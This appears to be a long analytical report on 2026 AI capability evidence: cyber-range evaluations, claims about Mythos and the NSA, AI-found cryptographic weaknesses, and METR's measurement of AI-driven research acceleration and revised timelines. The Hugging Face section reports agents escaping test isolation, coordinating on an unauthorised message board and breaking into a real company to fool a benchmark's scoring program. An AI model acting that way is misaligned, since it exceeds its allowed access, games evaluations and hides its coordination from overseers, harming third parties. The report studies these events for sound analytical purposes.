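For example, if the best models had been gaining two points a month on an index, the trend might point to a score of 100 in April 2026. A model that scored 114 that month would have reached the level predicted for November, so it would be seven months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, was also about three months ahead of the trend, so a seven-month lead over the trend doesn't mean that competitors needed seven months to catch up. One unusually high score also doesn't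 show that progress has permanently sped up, because later models might fall back towards the trend.

The estimate is also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five months for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview could therefore be no more unusual than GPT-5.5, or it could represent more than a year's progress at once.

Newer, harder benchmarks showed a larger gap between the two models, but people who thought they were about equally good had reasonable grounds. Some had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. Others relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated, including Cybench, the hacking test whose results respondents to the 2025 survey had underestimated most.

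### Whether Mythos was better at finding flaws

No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws organisations had recorded. Among 21 notable organisations, the number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may have greatly improved the search for flaws, but the organisations were also searching much harder than before, and Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline, so 3.6 times as much searching, at 2025's rate of discovery per hour, would explain the whole rise without any improvement in the model.

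Companies that used Mythos Preview praised it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared it to an elite security researcher but said it had not found entirely new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in less than three weeks. That figure covered OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so it does not isolate Mythos's contribution.

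Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Experts had already audited the code heavily, and the maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it, so even a good searcher would have found little. But the result does suggest that earlier models could find most of what Mythos could.

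Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's practical advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. That could still save a lot of work. Suppose two models each find ten real flaws, but one lists them among 100 reports and the other among 12. If an engineer needs two hours to check each report, the longer list takes 200 hours and the shorter one 24. A small software project might never finish the longer list, leaving some real flaws unrepaired.

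### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Across ten attempts it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. AISI has since tested newer models and built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy.

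| Reported | Network | Model | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
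| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare similar models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as the one between three successes and six would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

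The two older networks were also fairly easy targets. The models started with access to each network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI said in April that it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy comes closer to answering that question. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security controls and that its designers did not plant a route for intruders. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of achieving them.

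The result surprised even the testers at AISI, who design the hardest tests. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that they had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer".

Zero Energy still differs from a real company. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. However, OpenAI's own assessment is broadly consistent with AISI's. In September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

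AISI also measures time horizons on shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for these horizons fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, which raised the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

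If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it becomes 2.8 times as long in seven months. Epoch AI's interval of three to 13 months gives a range of 1.6 to 6.8 times. This conversion is rough because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

AISI is also running out of tasks difficult enough to measure models' time horizons. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI gives models a deliberately small computing budget for each task. Without that limit, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

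### Senator Warner's account

At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner said Rudd told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks.

SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Warner made the remark while arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. The Economist quoted it accurately, but social media users spread it without that context. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, which draws on an Associated Press report, explains that the break-in was part of a controlled exercise. The NSA also had authorised access to Mythos. Warner's remark does not imply that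 the model attacked the government on its own or that an enemy used it.

News outlets disagreed even about which systems the remark covered. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* refers at one point to nearly every classified system on which the model was tested, while Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* refers to nearly all the classified systems that the NSA and Cyber Command manage. If testers had picked ten old systems and Mythos had broken into nine, the first description would be accurate, but nearly all of the government's classified systems would be untouched.

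No government agency has publicly confirmed the account, as IBTimes UK notes. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) doubts it because it consists of one second-hand quotation with almost no public technical detail. The public does not know how many systems the testers chose, whether the model started with access to them, how much people helped it or whether anyone was defending the systems. "Broke into" could mean reading one unimportant file or taking control of an entire network.

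These details determine how remarkable the result was. If Mythos began inside poorly defended systems, breaking into them within hours would fit what AISI had seen in The Last Ones. If it began outside well-defended ones, the result would go far beyond anything in the public tests of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which suggests that stronger defences could still stop at least some frontier models. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for Anthropic's models. Warner's account is good evidence that an exercise alarmed a senior official, but it is too vague to establish what Mythos could do.

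### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month after Warner's remark, AI agents carried out a real attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, when its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents had often been attempting impossible tasks. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, and its designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of exploit the test demands. That leaves roughly 270 to 360 tasks that no honest attempt could solve. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computing power to spend on a task that might be impossible.

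OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at its offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never used the board.

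According to the investigators, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many early reports said that the agents had done it to steal the test's answers, but the agents could already generate those themselves. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers and to reject any that came from cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

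The scale of the attack surprised even people who had followed the story. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by a member of the investigating team, says that earlier reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other had sounded like a garbled account of something ordinary. OpenAI was slow to notice its own involvement. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had reached its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

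The incident is stronger evidence that AI agents can complete a whole attack than any cyber range test, because Hugging Face was a working company with real defences. But the attack involved hundreds of agents, some running on an unreleased research model, with far more computing power than OpenAI's customers can buy for a task. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what a single copy of a public model could do.

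The evidence about motive has limits too. The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning, but there was so much of it that they had other AI agents read most of it, and they say those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study and had the right to remove confidential information, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to succeed at any cost.

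Benchmark scores also look less trustworthy after this, because the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without exploiting the flaws. A high score could therefore partly reflect cheating. To rule this out, testers have to examine how a model reached its answers, which is slow when a single test involves thousands of very long records.

### Why a mathematical weakness may not be a usable attack

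Codebreaking is harder to judge than an exploit, because a discovery can be important mathematics and still not let anyone read a single message.

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a mathematician found a shortcut that made the search a thousand times faster, a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would still need about 11 billion years to finish. If a better shortcut reduced the search to 2⁶⁴ possibilities, the same machine would finish in about 18 seconds. Cryptographers would call both shortcuts weaknesses, but only the second would let anyone read the messages.

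Other obstacles can keep a weakness from leading to an attack. The method may need more memory than any computer has, or a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. It may also work only on a simplified version of the algorithm (the mathematical procedure for scrambling data), which researchers often attack first to see how large a safety margin the real one has.

In July 2026, researchers using Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK and AES, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to prove who sent a message, and is designed to withstand quantum computers. AES is the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the new attack applies only to a version with fewer rounds than real systems use. Neither attack affected any system in operation.

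The HAWK result is also easier for others to check than the AES result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a theoretical speed-up that nobody can confirm by running it. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to vet its formal statement, as with the invariant subspace problem.

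### The December 2026 findings

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are more serious than the July results because they affect cryptography in everyday use. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that researchers at each company found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, and the discoveries prompted the NSA's warning of 2 December. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

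Constantin (2026) takes the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* from one of the statement's most important points, that the models did not create the weaknesses, which lie in the mathematics itself. A software update can fix a programming mistake but not a flaw in the mathematics, so users have to move to another algorithm. Because the weaknesses were already there, someone else may have found them years ago and kept quiet.

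The companies leave out most of what outsiders need to judge how bad the weaknesses are. They don't name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They also don't say whether both companies found the same weakness, how much faster it makes an attack or whether anyone has used it to recover a real key. The findings could therefore range from a worrying reduction in the safety margin to an attack that a well-funded government could soon carry out.

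British officials provide the best outside confirmation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports a briefing by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Whitehouse said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He would not identify them or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said people should not generally worry about their bank accounts. The prime minister's office likewise described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

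This confirmation is valuable because the NCSC had no product to promote, but it isn't fully independent. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had reproduced it. He said questions about who made the discovery should go to the NSA.

On 30 November Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the cryptography intended to replace today's. Whitehouse said this research and the separate discovery behind the NSA's warning were "not in the same ballpark". Someone who confused the two might conclude that the new standards were as weak as the old algorithms, and delay the switch that both the companies and the governments recommend.

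The companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The NCSC has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the country's most important systems. These dates may reflect less disagreement than they appear to, because a technology company can replace its own software much faster than a country can. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse.

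The findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption in online finance, according to the news site Bloomingbit, which cites the Financial Times. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number, 617 digits long in RSA-2048, into its two prime factors. The weaknesses may have nothing to do with RSA, or they may make RSA-2048 somewhat easier to attack but still impractical to break.

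The joint statement fits part of Jim VandeHei's account in Axios of a secret NSA effort to slow AI down. The companies confirm that they consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. But they do not mention any request to slow down, and they argue publicly against slowing such research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that a slowdown would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

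## Whether AI is speeding up AI research, and how timelines were revised

Whether AI is speeding up AI research is hard to test, because there is no check comparable to a program that verifies a proof or a simulated network that shows whether an attack worked. Researchers have to measure how fast models are improving, compare that with an earlier period, and separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff, more computing power and better training methods. Most of the data belongs to the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes how people looked at the same use of AI in laboratories and saw either a step towards full automation or the routine use of better software. In November, METR published measurements from inside Anthropic, and several forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier.

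### What METR measured

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not use the models themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of released Anthropic models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

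The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, but an index can track progress for longer because harder tests can be added. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Taking other evidence into account, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

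The 95% confidence interval for the index, 1.5 to 2.8, is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions that turn test results into a measure of ability. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

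This assumption matters because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. If a model improves from 50% to 55% on a test, its odds of solving a typical task rise by a factor of 1.2, compared with a factor of 2.1 if it improves from 90% to 95%. Both gains are five percentage points, but the second is nearly four times as large when measured by the logarithm of the odds. An analyst who thinks the last few tasks are not much harder than the rest would count the second gain as much smaller. At the low end of METR's range, there was hardly any speed-up.

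The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, so even an accurate comparison might make its recent progress look better than it was.

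Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had changed just once, in a single jump with Mythos Preview. Suppose an index had been rising by ten points a year. A one-off jump of nine extra points and a lasting rise to 19 points a year would both add 19 points in the first year, but after two years the total gains would be 29 and 38 points. Only about a year of data exists, so the newest models matter a great deal. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, and found that the latest ones made a lasting change more plausible. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

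### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could say where its conclusions depended on redacted material. It added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

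Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is credible, because a detailed account of what had sped up Anthropic's research would be useful to its rivals. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The published numbers are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one, so readers have to trust METR for the narrower conclusion that the pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research before METR had reached a conclusion.

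An earlier discrepancy between Anthropic's public and private statements gives readers some reason to take METR's word seriously. In August Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated, as Benzinga (2026) reported. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and the company thought more than twofold was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

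Anthropic's safety policy recognises "dramatic acceleration" when two conditions hold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automated research rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

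### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. In late 2025, when the pace first picked up, it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

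Staff also estimated their own productivity in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. On average, they said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and had found that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

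Counting how much code engineers write is no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Engineers write more code when it takes less effort, including code they would not have bothered to write before.

Cotra approached the question from the other side, by asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Better models come from larger training runs and from better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work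 and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, tripling the rate therefore requires nine times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required increase in labour grows over time, and Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

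That is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement is limited evidence that either figure is right. Cotra's figure depends on METR being right about both the doubling and its main cause, so it cannot confirm either. The staff figure comes from a poll that METR hardly trusted.

In an earlier essay, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely, but that evidence for one would greatly shorten his timelines. By his strict definition, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI or with staff who, without AI, did four hours' work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. By this standard, an engineer who programs ten times as fast but spends half the week on other work is less than twice as productive.

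AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which has evaluated models on this skill. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose outcomes can be checked.

The skill matters because computing power for experiments may be what limits automated research. A model that could get the same findings from half the computing would have the same effect as doubling the laboratory's computers, which in Cotra's formula would speed up algorithmic progress by about 40%. But success on checkable tasks is weak evidence of whether a model would have backed a research programme that took three years to prove worthwhile.

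### An earlier acceleration with a different cause

AI progress had already sped up once without AI doing much of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested four measures for acceleration: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, METR's 50% time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked which best predicted the later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a particular date.

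Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also predicted the data well, so the study could not establish whether progress had moved to a new steady pace or would keep accelerating.

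WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. METR's assessment has the same limitation.

Epoch AI linked the acceleration to reinforcement learning and to letting models use more computing power on each answer, which researchers introduced in 2024. A faster trend alone is therefore not evidence that AI is automating research. METR's baseline runs to October 2025 and includes part of this earlier acceleration, so METR probably did not just measure the same change again. But another improvement in training could have produced some of the later acceleration, and outsiders cannot see the evidence that led METR to attribute most of it to AI.

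### Longer timelines in late 2025, shorter ones in spring 2026

Before these findings, timelines had moved in both directions. In the second half of 2025, several well-known forecasters expected powerful AI later than they had in the spring. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written after GPT-5 came out in August, Greenblatt extrapolated from the model's 80% time horizon of about 25 minutes. A month of work is about 400 times as long, so reaching it would take between eight and nine doublings, or four years at 170 days each. He thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially around then. If METR is right, the substantial speed-up came after little more than one year, when models were still far from completing month-long tasks reliably.

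The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later. Its new forecasting model, published around the turn of the year, focused on the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder milestone had been 2030 when *AI 2027* appeared.

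These dates soon looked too late. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* noted that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and suggested a median of about three years to artificial general intelligence. But it predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been able to scale up reinforcement learning quickly only while it used a small part of their computing budgets. A company that devotes 1% of its computing budget to reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold, but one that already devotes half can only double it.

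In April Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their dates forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, partly because time horizons were growing faster on METR's revised test. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and now thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year rather than the three he had previously estimated. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months. Kokotajlo and colleagues also noted that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

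Combined revenue can overstate an acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Yet Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year all along, and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If two companies start at the same size and grow tenfold and 3.5-fold every year, their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither has sped up. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the total.

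The LEAP panel's forecasts changed much less. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. Panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. The change was clearer in the share of experts who thought the likeliest outcome was "technology of the century", the level of electricity, which rose from 38% to 53%.

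The experts' median date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Those dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would think it 50% likely to arrive by about 2057. Under the panel's demanding definition, the AI had to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The survey closed six months before METR published its assessment, so the forecasts do not reflect that evidence.

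The table lists the main forecasts in order. They cover different milestones, so a later date for one doesn't necessarily contradict an earlier date for another.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| Around January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
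| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| June 2026 | LEAP experts | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project authors | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

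### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Five days after METR's publication, Lifland and colleagues announced the largest of these revisions. They first estimated AI-driven acceleration, the part of the speed-up due to using AI in AI research. METR had said that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated 80% of a doubling as 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times the old pace. Adding 80% to the old pace would give 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference. METR's uncertainty matters much more, because if progress had sped up only 1.3 times, the same calculation would give 1.2.

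Their August forecasts had made a figure of 1.7 by November look very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave it less than a 4% chance. His median estimate in August was that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months, which implies programmers about 2.5 times as fast by November. If AI helped equally with all other research, overall progress under Cotra's formula would be only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. An overall figure of 1.7 requires researchers to be four to six times as productive. The project's model is more complicated than this, but the simple version shows why METR's finding surprised them so much. Many of them had believed that AI was helping programmers, but not enough to change the pace of the whole company.

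The forecasters then used METR's finding to select among simulated futures. They run their model many times with different values for quantities they are unsure about, such as how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. They kept only the runs in which AI-driven acceleration was about 1.7 in November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because most of the runs kept at first had climbed to 1.7 more steeply, and runs that climbed more steeply before November usually did so afterwards too.

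Simpler methods gave somewhat later dates. If AI's ability to choose experiments kept improving at its recent rate, the date would be July or September 2027. Anthropic's chart of research automation pointed to late 2027, and the growth in staff members' own productivity estimates pointed to mid-2028. All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028.

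Several of the methods use Anthropic's data from the same few months, so the agreement between them is less reassuring than it seems. If Anthropic's staff overestimate what AI does for them, both the productivity estimates and the automation chart may be too high. However, the straight-line forecast reaches 2027 without a runaway feedback loop, as long as the faster pace lasts for another year.

### Does the evidence support the new dates?

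Selecting simulated futures is a sound method if the measurement is right, but a wrong measurement leads forecasters to keep the futures they should discard. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that acceleration is 1.7 or more. If it is, METR would report something like its actual finding 80% of the time. If it isn't, noise, an unusually slow baseline or another cause would still lead METR to report the same thing 10% of the time. The forecaster should then raise the 4% to 25%. If the chance of a misleading finding were 2% instead of 10%, the forecaster should raise it to 62%. The dispute over the new dates is therefore largely about how easily METR could have been misled, which is hard to judge when most of the best evidence is secret.

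Lifland and colleagues also could not establish why their model had failed. They listed possible causes and called their analysis preliminary. The model had given less than a 4% chance to what then happened, so its structure may be wrong as well as its settings, and selecting among its runs can correct only the settings.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed position about two weeks later. The most important objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use to try out ideas. If Anthropic had doubled its experimental compute relative to its usual trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under one of Greenblatt's models, with no extra help from AI. Cotra's formula gives between 1.2 and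 1.3.

If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company also had good reason to buy or reassign computing power for them, since a researcher who has ten ideas a week needs more computers than one who has two. Tadepalli expects the extra computing to have mattered about as much as the AI. AI may still have caused the speed-up indirectly, by making the computers worth buying. But the difference matters for a forecast, because a company can copy a better model to every researcher at once, while it has to pay for more computers, wait for someone to build them, or take them from other work.

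Tadepalli also doubts that researchers have become anything like seven times as fast, the figure that the earlier explainer needed to account for most of the acceleration. His argument assumes that doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the staff, since colleagues have to coordinate and often duplicate each other's work. Sevenfold speed would then be worth a staff 49 times as large, and Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject that trade.

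OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, that implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress is 1.1 times as fast. OpenAI's question compares two generations of AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli thinks the real effect is somewhat larger. But people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked to choose a multiple by emoji.

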